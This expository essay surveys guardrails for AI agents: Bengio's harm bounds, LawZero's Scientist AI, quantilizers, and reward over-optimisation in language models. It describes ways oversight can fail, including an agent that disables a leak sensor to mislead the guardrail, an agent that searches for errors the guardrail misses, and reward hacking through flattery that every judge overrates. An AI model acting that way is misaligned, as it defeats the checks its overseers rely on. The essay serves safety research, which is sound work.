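Designers can put a separate program, called a guardrail, between an agent and the world instead of making the agent itself cautious. The guardrail estimates the chance of harm from each action the agent proposes and blocks the action if that chance is too high. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that safety tests before release can't replace this check. An AI that passes them may still be dangerous, because the testers missed the situation in which it misbehaves or because it recognised that it was being tested.

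The guardrail has to estimate harm without knowing which theory of the world is true. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to a committee of experts whose theories fit the evidence equally well. One expert is right, but nobody knows which. Suppose nine out of ten experts consider an action harmless and the tenth gives it a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster. The average is 4 percent, so a guardrail that averages the estimates and blocks anything above 5 percent lets the action through, even though the chance of disaster is 40 percent if the tenth expert is right. A guardrail that uses the highest estimate blocks the action, and its estimate is never lower than that of the expert who is right.

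If each expert is equally likely to be right, the averaging guardrail's 4 percent is the correct probability given what the committee knows. The cautious guardrail is designed to keep risk low in the actual world, rather than on average over possible worlds. The drawback is that it blocks a harmless action in the nine cases out of ten where the tenth expert is wrong.

Someone can always invent a theory under which an action is disastrous, so the guardrail must exclude far-fetched theories without excluding the true one. Bengio, Cohen and their co-authors use the posterior to do this.

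### When observations are independent

Suppose every observation is an independent draw from the same unknown distribution, and the guardrail's list of theories includes the true one, with a positive prior. As observations accumulate, the posterior on the true theory approaches 1. For each proposed action, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the chance of harm under that theory. It then uses the chance of harm given by the theory with the largest product.

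Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough observations, this estimate is never below the true chance of harm. Suppose the true theory has posterior p\* and gives a chance of harm h\*, while the chosen theory has posterior p and gives a chance of harm h. The guardrail chose the theory with the largest product of posterior and chance of harm, so ph ≥ p\*h\*. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, p\* ≥ p, so p\*h ≥ ph ≥ p\*h\*, and therefore h ≥ h\*.

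Before that point, the estimate can be far too low. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.05 and a harm probability of 0.9, which multiply to 0.045. If a rival has a posterior of 0.95 and a harm probability of 0.06, its product is higher, at 0.057, so the guardrail uses the rival's estimate and reports a 6 percent risk when the real risk is 90 percent. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough, and evidence about rare events accumulates slowly. If a machine part fails on 2 percent of uses and the rate under a rival theory is 1 percent, the odds between the theories typically take about 1,200 uses to shift by a factor of 100.

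The theorem also excludes most agents, because an agent's actions affect what it observes next.

### When they are not

The second result allows any sequence of observations. It relies on the fact behind the pessimistic agent's safety proof, that a true theory seldom loses much of its weight. If the true theory has prior w, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior never falls below δw. As long as it doesn't,

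h\* = p\*h\*/p\* ≤ p\*h\*/(δw) ≤ (largest value of ph over all theories)/(δw).

This is the weak bound. The guardrail can calculate the right-hand side if someone supplies a value for w. The failure allowance δ covers the whole sequence at once, so it doesn't grow with the number of decisions.

Dividing by δw often makes the bound useless. With a failure allowance of 1 percent and a prior of 0.01 on the truth, δw is 0.0001. A theory with a posterior of 0.0001 that predicts harm with certainty then raises the bound to 1, which no probability can exceed. Even a theory under which the action is fairly safe can do this. If its posterior is 0.9 and its chance of harm is 1 in 1,000, the bound is at least 9.

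A stronger bound uses a plausibility cutoff similar to the one in the pessimistic imitator. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory only if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory above it. If α is below δw, the guardrail keeps the true theory at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever the true theory is kept, the highest chance of harm among the kept theories is at least the true chance. The table shows both bounds for four theories, with α = 0.00009.

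| Posterior | Chance of harm | Value in the weak bound | Value in the strong bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 9 | 0.001 |
| 0.09989 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 1 | 0.1 | ignored |

Each bound is the largest value in its column, so neither gives any protection here. But if new evidence ruled out the theory whose posterior is 0.0001, the strong bound would fall to 2 percent, while the weak one would still be useless.

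An averaging guardrail can offer the same guarantee if its threshold is strict enough. The average chance of harm is at least p\*h\*, which is at least 0.0001 × h\*. Blocking every action whose average is above 0.000005 therefore keeps the true chance below 5 percent, with the same 99 percent confidence. The committee went wrong because it combined averaging with a threshold of 5 percent. But the cutoff guardrail blocks fewer harmless actions. Once the evidence has eliminated the theory with a posterior of 0.0001, the cutoff guardrail approves the action in the table at a threshold of 5 percent. The strict averaging guardrail still blocks it, because the average is about 0.3 percent.

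No general lower bound on the true theory's posterior can be much higher than δw. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the true theory assigns probability δ to the first observation, a rival theory assigns it probability 1, and the two make the same predictions afterwards. If that observation occurs, the true theory's weight falls to roughly δ times its prior and never recovers.

### The exploding bandit

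To test the guardrails, Bengio and colleagues simulated a bandit with ten arms. Each arm has a random subset of ten possible features, which the agent can see. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list, and each pull adds normal noise with a variance of 1. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely, updates after every pull, and tends to choose arms with a high expected reward. If a single reward exceeds the best arm's average, the bandit explodes and the agent dies. Otherwise the episode lasts 25 pulls.

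Each of the four guardrails in the test blocked any arm whose estimated chance of explosion exceeded a threshold C, and the episode ended if it blocked all ten arms. One guardrail used the estimate for independent data, although these data aren't independent. Another used the plausibility cutoff, a third averaged over the posterior, and the last "cheated" by using the true list.

Over 10,000 episodes, both the cheating guardrail and the averaging one prevented every death when C was small enough. At C = 0.1, even the cheating guardrail let the agent die fairly often, because risks add up over an episode. An agent that made 25 pulls, each with a 10 percent chance of explosion, would die 93 percent of the time.

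The design also lets us calculate how much reward is lost with a strict threshold, even when the guardrail is based on the true theory. Suppose the best arm gives an average reward of 4, and the agent keeps pulling one arm until it dies or the episode ends.

| Arm's average reward | Chance of explosion per pull | Chance of death in an episode | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | nearly 100% | 8 |
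| 3 | 16% | 99% | 19 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 44% | 38 |
| 1 | 0.13% | 3% | 25 |

With C = 0.1, the guardrail allows the arm with an average reward of 2, and with C = 0.01 it allows only the arm with an average reward of 1. The stricter threshold reduces the chance of death from 44 to 3 percent and the reward by about a third. With either threshold, the agent earns far more than it would by always pulling the best arm, because death also ends the rewards.

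A guardrail without access to the true list gives up more reward than one with it. The theorem requires α to be below 1/1,024, and any such cutoff keeps all 1,024 lists at the start. For each arm, there is one list under which all of the arm's features add to its reward, giving the arm a high chance of exploding. The guardrail would therefore block nearly every arm before the first pull, and often end the episode with no reward. A larger α would let the agent play, but without the theorem's guarantee.

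The test was also unusually favorable to averaging, because the agent's prior matched the distribution from which the experimenters drew the hidden list. With a matching prior, about 1 percent of the pulls that an averaging guardrail gives a 1 percent chance of exploding will explode. A misleading prior would better test whether the most cautious plausible theory is worth considering.

### What the theorems leave open

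Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among the open problems. Some simple theories that predict disaster remain consistent with the data no matter how much there is, as do the models that keep the pessimistic agent from trying anything new. If one of these theories passes the cutoff, the guardrail blocks the action.

A guardrail for a real AI would also need a fast way to estimate the posterior. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to do this. Bengio points out that the estimates should improve with more computing power, so the guardrail could get safer as AI gets stronger. Finding the most cautious theory is even harder. If α is 0.0001 and the leading theory has a posterior of 0.5, up to about 6,900 theories can pass the cutoff, and the guardrail has to find the most cautious one before every action.

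Errors in the estimate are especially dangerous if the agent can search for them, as the misaligned AI does when it looks for a plan all its reviewers miss. If the guardrail wrongly approves one in 10,000 harmful actions, even an agent that proposes 10,000 of them at random has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through.

Developers would also need a source of data to tell the guardrail what counts as harm, but they wouldn't have to write down an exact rule. Bengio and colleagues hope that a guardrail could take instructions in ordinary language and assign a probability to each interpretation.

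An agent can tamper with any record of harm. Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant where a sensor records leaks. One theory predicts real leaks and another predicts what the sensor will record, and the two agree while the sensor works. If the agent disables the sensor, the record shows no more leaks. If leaks actually occur on 10 percent of days, a hundred days with no recorded leaks multiply the odds in favour of the theory about the record by about 38,000. The guardrail would come to treat a disabled sensor as a sign of safety. But before the first tampering, no evidence can distinguish the two theories, so a low enough cutoff keeps both. If the guardrail counts tampering itself as harm, it can then block the first attempt.

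### If no theory is true

All these bounds assume that the true theory is on the list, the assumption that infra-Bayesianism tries to avoid. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical essay, objects that the bounds guarantee nothing if the true theory is missing. It adds that for an AI with a wide range of tasks, checking whether the list contains an adequate theory of the world amounts to solving the original safety problem.

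Bengio and colleagues offer a partial fallback for when the data are independent and no theory on the list is true. The posterior then concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, measured by how well they predict the observations. But the theory that predicts ordinary observations best may be wrong about harm.

Suppose theories A and B are both false and start with equal weight. B correctly predicts that an action is dangerous, but A assigns ordinary observations a probability that is typically 1 percent higher than B does. After 1,000 observations, the odds favour A by about 21,000 to 1, and B's weight falls below a cutoff of 0.0001. This would almost never happen if B were true, but when both theories are false, B can be excluded because of small errors unrelated to the danger.

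The essay is right that nobody can check the assumption for an AI that may do anything. In a narrow setting, such as a single chemical plant, engineers may have a better idea of which theories to include. Bengio and colleagues also hope to replace complete theories with partial ones, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong, so that no single theory has to describe everything correctly.

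### Scientist AI

According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. Its main project is Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. LawZero wants to use it as a guardrail for other AI systems and was still developing it in November 2026.

The designers want a predictor without goals, since a guardrail with goals could misreport risks to achieve them. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes two precautions. First, the training data distinguish between "X is true" and "someone wrote that X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Second, training never rewards the predictor for what happens as a result of its answers. Otherwise it might learn to influence events so that its forecasts come true.

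Before releasing an answer, the system compares the probability of harm if it answers with the probability if it does not. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that it would and a 30 percent chance that giving this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds the answer.

The formal version measures the increase in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of harm. If silence left a 1 percent chance of harm, answering would multiply the odds by about 42. If silence left a 29 percent chance, answering would multiply them by only 1.05, and the guardrail might let the answer through. The rule therefore limits only how much the system adds to a danger.

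This guardrail now uses the predictor's estimate of the posterior probability of harm, which averages over theories, instead of the most cautious plausible theory. A lone theory that warns of harm could therefore be outweighed by the others again, unless the designers set a strict threshold.

### The safety case of 2026

In July 2026, LawZero published a formal argument that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount, compared with never answering. They group predictors by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the correct posterior, and prove that

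probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, when the networks' settings are still random. C is the largest factor by which training can raise that fraction at any level. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines, because it only adds up the probabilities over the levels of loss. How useful the bound is depends on C and R, which Bengio and colleagues concede nobody can compute directly.

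Their case for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1 percent of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the errors could easily have a common cause. If one predictor in a thousand wrongly predicted that flattery was harmless, and this was enough for the guardrail to approve every message, R would be at least about one in a thousand, however many messages there were.

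C is plausibly small, because training never rewards the consequences of answers and so does not directly favour predictors that cause harm. But doing well in training could still be accidentally linked to being dangerous.

The theorem also measures harm by the correct posterior, not by what actually happens. If the data contain no sign of some hazard, a predictor that misses it doesn't count as dangerous. The argument assumes, too, that answers that are acceptable individually are also acceptable together. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects added up, the odds would rise by a factor of about 22,000.

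LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) limits its argument to one risk, that the predictor develops hidden goals. It excludes deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes and larger agents built around the predictor. LawZero also says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of training, but the guardrail still withholds accurate answers, and the safety case doesn't measure how many useful answers users would lose.

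Critics disagree about how much it helps to distinguish a predictor from an agent. A program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays its highest-rated move. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* adds that no theorem about training can stop people from building an agent around the predictor. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the method would fall short and that, if it worked, it would lead to the same alignment failures as agentic AI.

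Defenders reply that training still matters, because a predictor trained to be accurate doesn't choose its answers for their effects, whatever people do with those answers. That is a good reason to prefer it as a guardrail, which only has to report a probability, but it is less reassuring if people ask the predictor for plans and carry them out.

Another objection is that a predictor might contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Scientist AI has to state, in ordinary language, the hypotheses it relies on, and training penalises it for explanations that don't fit its probabilities. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a partial solution, since a network may contain knowledge that it can't put into words.

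They also propose testing the safety case by training many predictors from different random starting points, then searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

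## Pursuing a goal that may be misstated

The guardrail could be wrong about the facts, but it had been told what counts as harm. An agent may also understand the facts perfectly and still do damage because its designers left something out of its goal. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent tasked with making money on the stock market. If its goal doesn't mention the rest of the economy, the agent has no reason to avoid a profitable plan that also crashes the market.

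An averaging agent would need a prior over the goals its designers might have meant. A worst-case agent would instead act as if an adversary had chosen the error in its goal, within some limit.

### Choosing from the best tenth

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent of the second kind, the quantilizer. It starts from a stated goal, which gives every action a measured utility, and a trusted distribution over actions, such as how often a careful person would take each one. It ranks the actions by measured utility and keeps them from the top down until their trusted probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. If the last action would take the total past q, the quantilizer keeps only part of that action's probability. It then picks one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to the probability it kept for each. With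 q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser that chooses only among actions the trusted distribution could produce.

Suppose careful traders choose equally often among 1,000 plans, one of which would crash the market at a hidden cost of 1. A trader's expected hidden cost is 0.001. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 most profitable plans, so its expected hidden cost is 0.01 if the dangerous plan is among them and 0 otherwise. A maximiser always picks the most profitable plan, so its hidden cost is 1 if that plan is the dangerous one. The dangerous plan could be the most profitable precisely because it crashes the market.

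The general guarantee takes one line to prove. Let γ(a) be the trusted probability of action a and Q(a) the quantilizer's. The quantilizer either drops an action or divides its probability by q, so Q(a) is never more than γ(a)/q. If the hidden cost c(a) is never negative, then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a).

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times the expected hidden cost under the trusted distribution. If q = 0.1 and the expected cost under the trusted distribution is 0.001, the limit is 0.01, whatever the cost consists of and whichever actions cause it.

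### The best rule against a hidden cost

Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee achieves more measured utility. If a rule gives any action a probability above γ(a)/q, an adversary can put the whole hidden cost on that action, making the rule's expected cost more than 1/q times the expected cost under the trusted distribution γ. Every rule with the guarantee must therefore keep each action's probability at or below γ(a)/q. The quantilizer maximizes measured utility under that cap by giving the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out.

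If the designers can also put an upper limit k on the trusted distribution's hidden harm, they can choose the q that maximizes the guaranteed value, which is the average measured utility minus k/q. Suppose the measured utilities of trusted actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction q of actions then has an average measured utility of 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed value is 1 − q/2 − k/q. This is largest at q = √(2k), or at q = 1 if k is above one half.

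| q | Average measured utility | Guaranteed value, k = 0.001 | Guaranteed value, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.05 |
| 0.045 | 0.98 | 0.96 | −1.24 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −99 |

The quantilizer has to choose at random for the same reason the merchant rolled a die. If an agent always picks the same plan out of 1,000, the adversary needs to spoil only that plan. *when to use quantilization* points out that many compromises between imitating people and maximising utility share this weakness. For example, an agent that maximises its measured utility minus a penalty for unusual actions tends to settle on a single action.

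### How much power to give the adversary

Demski used the quantilizer as an example when arguing for adversarial assumptions. He argued that a prior over goals does not remove the problem, because the designers can misjudge the prior as easily as the goal, and an agent that maximises hard will exploit either mistake. A reader objected to this example that adversaries may be as hard to describe as a prior.

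The quantilizer does require less of its designers in one respect, because they don't have to list the things they may have forgotten. They only have to believe that the trusted behaviour seldom does harm, and for a familiar task they have some evidence of that. But they also need a value for k, and the table shows how much the guarantee depends on it. A q of 0.1 is close to ideal if k is 0.001, but if k is 0.1 the same q gives a guarantee below zero. Demski himself complained that nothing shows designers where to stop when adjusting q. The measured results keep improving as they lower it, and those measurements by definition leave out any hidden harm.

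The adversary's power also has a second dimension. The guarantee assumes that actions may be worse than they look but never better. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends the proof to hidden benefits of up to B. The limit on the expected hidden loss is then

k/q + (1 − q)B/q.

With q = 0.1, k = 0.001 and B = 1, the bound on the quantilizer's expected loss rises from 0.01 to 9.01. A trusted loss of 0.001 may now come from large harms and large benefits that nearly cancel, and the quantilizer might keep the harms and drop the benefits.

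Carey proves that if hidden benefits and losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If benefits are unlimited but losses are not, either imitation or plain maximisation has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers. So quantilizers suit narrow tasks better than broad ones, where an ordinary action may have enormous good or bad effects.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading goals. In one, the measured reward for a hopping robot was how far it leaned forward, and an agent trained to maximise this leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the maximiser kept the ball bouncing between two bumpers. Quantilizers that learned from recordings of human players got better true scores than the maximisers in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation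 in the other two. One of those was pinball, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. A shortage of data may be part of the reason, since the best tenth of the 380 recorded games is only 38 games.

### A hundred decisions

The guarantee covers only a single choice. If an agent makes 100 decisions and applies a 0.1-quantilizer to each one separately, each action can be up to 10 times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so the whole sequence can be up to 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely. If harm depends on the combination of actions, the limit on the expected hidden cost is 10¹⁰⁰ × 0.001, which is too large to be useful.

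The limit is much lower if each decision does its own separate harm and the harms add up. It is then 100 × 0.01 = 1, only 10 times the trusted total of 0.1. But designers can't always assume this. For example, a trading agent might buy or sell one share every minute, where a careful trader would do each half the time. Suppose another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and runs the record as a program after a million minutes. The agent could then write a harmful program through its trades, even though it is never more than twice as likely as the careful trader to make any given trade.

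The agent can keep the original guarantee if it treats the 100 decisions as one plan and quantilizes over whole plans. Each plan is then at most 10 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. That is an average factor of only 1.023 per decision, which leaves little room for improvement. If the decisions' measured payoffs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average total is 50 under the trusted distribution, 95 with a separate quantilizer for each decision, and about 55 with one quantilizer over whole plans.

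A related worry is that an agent may hand its task to a maximiser, since that is an effective way to score well. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid this if delegating to a maximiser is very unusual under the trusted distribution. Demski pointed out that this protection weakens in a world full of highly capable AI systems, where delegating to one is easy and ordinary.

### Better scores and worse answers

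Developers of language models routinely work with a misstated goal. People compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They can also leave the language model unchanged, generate N answers to each question and return the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-N.

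At first, higher scores mean better answers, but past some point the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured it with a small Llama model on GSM8K school mathematics problems. The selected answers were right 79.3 percent of the time with the best choice of N, the number of answers to choose from, and 71.5 percent of the time when N was 512.

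Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample can make the result worse. Suppose that one answer in 100 is wrong but written in a way that gets the top score. The chance that a sample contains at least one such answer is about 5 percent with 5 answers and about 99 percent with 512. Whenever the sample contains one, best-of-N will return it.

Best-of-N is close to a quantilizer, as *explained simply quantilizers* notes. An answer can win only if it is among the N draws, so its chance of winning is at most N times its chance on a single draw. The expected hidden cost of best-of-10 is therefore at most 10 times that of a single draw from the language model, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. But people usually raise N to get better answers, and each increase raises this limit, which weakens the protection.

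### Pessimism while choosing an answer

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, limit the adversary differently, by capping the average squared difference between the measured and true reward, over the language model's ordinary answers, at ε². Under best-of-N, the loss from these errors can grow in proportion to ε√N. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the loss can be roughly 0.1 for 100 answers and 1, the whole scale, for 10,000.

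Against this adversary, what matters is the average squared ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one. If that average is C, the expected error is at most ε√C. For a 0.1-quantilizer C is 10, so with ε = 0.01 the limit is about 0.03. Huang and colleagues designed their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, to earn a high measured reward while keeping C small:

1. The algorithm draws N answers and scores them.
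2. It finds the threshold λ at which the answers' excess over λ, counting lower scores as zero, averages β. The designers choose β, and a larger value makes the algorithm more cautious.
3. It goes through the answers in turn, accepts each with a probability proportional to its excess over λ, and returns the first one it accepts.

For five answers that the language model is equally likely to give, the rules compare as follows.

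| Chance of returning the answer with a score of | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, large N | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

β sets how cautious the algorithm is, so N only determines how accurately it follows these probabilities. Huang and colleagues prove that the algorithm's performance never drops below a fixed level however large N gets, and that with the right β this level is the best possible up to a constant factor. Choosing that β requires knowing ε and how well the language model covers the good answers. The usual KL penalty can't match this guarantee on every problem, whatever weight the developers give it.

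In the main experiment, the model Phi-3-Mini answered questions from several tests, and four reward models scored the answers. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer. Best-of-N chose from 8,192 answers, and the pessimistic algorithm was allowed the same number.

| Reward model, smallest first | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MMLU, best-of-N | MMLU, pessimistic |
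|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 |
| GEMMA-RM | +4.1 | +5.6 | +7.6 | +14.3 |
| LLAMA-RM | +12.1 | +12.0 | +25.4 | +24.5 |
| ARMO-RM | +13.1 | +12.4 | +16.2 | +21.1 |

The MMLU questions were on mathematics and chemistry. Pessimism prevented most or all of the damage with the weakest reward model but didn't help with LLAMA-RM, where the slight losses are well within the margin of error, as are many of the other differences. The comparison also favours the pessimistic algorithm, because the researchers used the best β for each case but fixed N at a very high value. Yu and colleagues say that the method struggles to beat best-of-N when N is well chosen. They consider it too conservative, because it treats all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them.

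Their alternative lowers the score of each answer separately. They train a second, smaller network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on the language model's typical answers. The network does this badly on answers unlike those in its training, so a large error suggests that an answer is unusual. The method subtracts a weighted version of this error from the answer's score. In one case, a long, wrong answer fell from first out of 1,000 to 996th. In another, a short, correct answer rose from 976th to first.

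| Accuracy with the best N, then with N = 512 (percent) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The second network was trained only on answers to GSM8K problems. On the two harder tests, the best method was to ignore the reward model and return the most typical answer. This fits the quantilizer table, where the best choice was closer to imitation when the hidden cost was larger.

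Some of the benefit may have little to do with reasoning. Much of BigBench-Hard is multiple choice, and 1.7 percent accuracy is far below chance, so many of the selected answers probably broke the required format. The long answer that fell to 996th also broke it.

The kind of penalty matters too. When Yu and colleagues trained the second network on random features instead of the reward model's own, the penalty still helped at N = 512, where relying on it entirely raised accuracy from 71.2 to 72.9 percent. But accuracy at the best N fell from 78.9 to 77.0 percent, so this kind of caution would have hurt a developer who had already stopped at the right N.

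### Mistakes that every judge shares

Another way to detect doubtful scores is to train several reward models and compare their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random starting points. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement to measure true quality. In some runs they made a quarter of the training labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among people. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

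All three rules beat a single reward model at selecting the best of up to 12,500 answers, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the average still over-optimised, but the two cautious rules did not. When used to train the language model by reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Adding a small KL penalty then stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which did reduce performance.

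The variance rule resembles risk aversion in an agent that averages over its uncertainty, but it is also a worst-case rule. Suppose the agent's uncertainty about a reward is normal with mean m and variance v. An adversary may replace that distribution with a worse one, but each nat of KL divergence between the two adds τ to the agent's value. The adversary's best choice lowers that value to m − v/(2τ), the mean minus a multiple of the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that developers should have the reward model output a distribution for this purpose, and derives the adjusted reward under both Bayesian and worst-case treatments of that distribution.

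The following scores, from three imaginary reward models, show which mistakes each rule can detect.

| Answer | True quality | Three scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| Padded | 0.2 | 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Flattering | 0.2 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.83 |

The average ranks the padded answer above the honest one, while both cautious rules rank the honest one higher. All three rules rank the flattering answer first, because every model overrates it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that disagreement gives information about the errors of individual judges but not about an error they all make. Averaging has the same limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging an ensemble's scores reduces reward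 hacking by bringing the result closer to the true reward, but if every training run overrates flattery, adding more runs won't correct the error.

Evaluators from different developers may still fail together. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model earned rewards when evaluator models judged its solutions to be correct. When the model was its own evaluator, training eventually collapsed into reward hacking. Averaging its judgements with those of three models from other developers made the rewards smoother, but the same late collapse followed. The researchers did not try using the lowest of the four scores as the reward, which might have helped if at least one evaluator had still given the reward-hacking solutions a low score.

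Limits on how far an agent may depart from a trusted distribution don't depend on disagreement among the judges. If the language model flatters in 1 percent of its ordinary answers, a 0.1-quantilizer flatters in at most 10 percent, even when every judge gives flattery the top score. But the limit doesn't help if the language model flatters in a third of its answers, because 10 times that rate is more than 100 percent.
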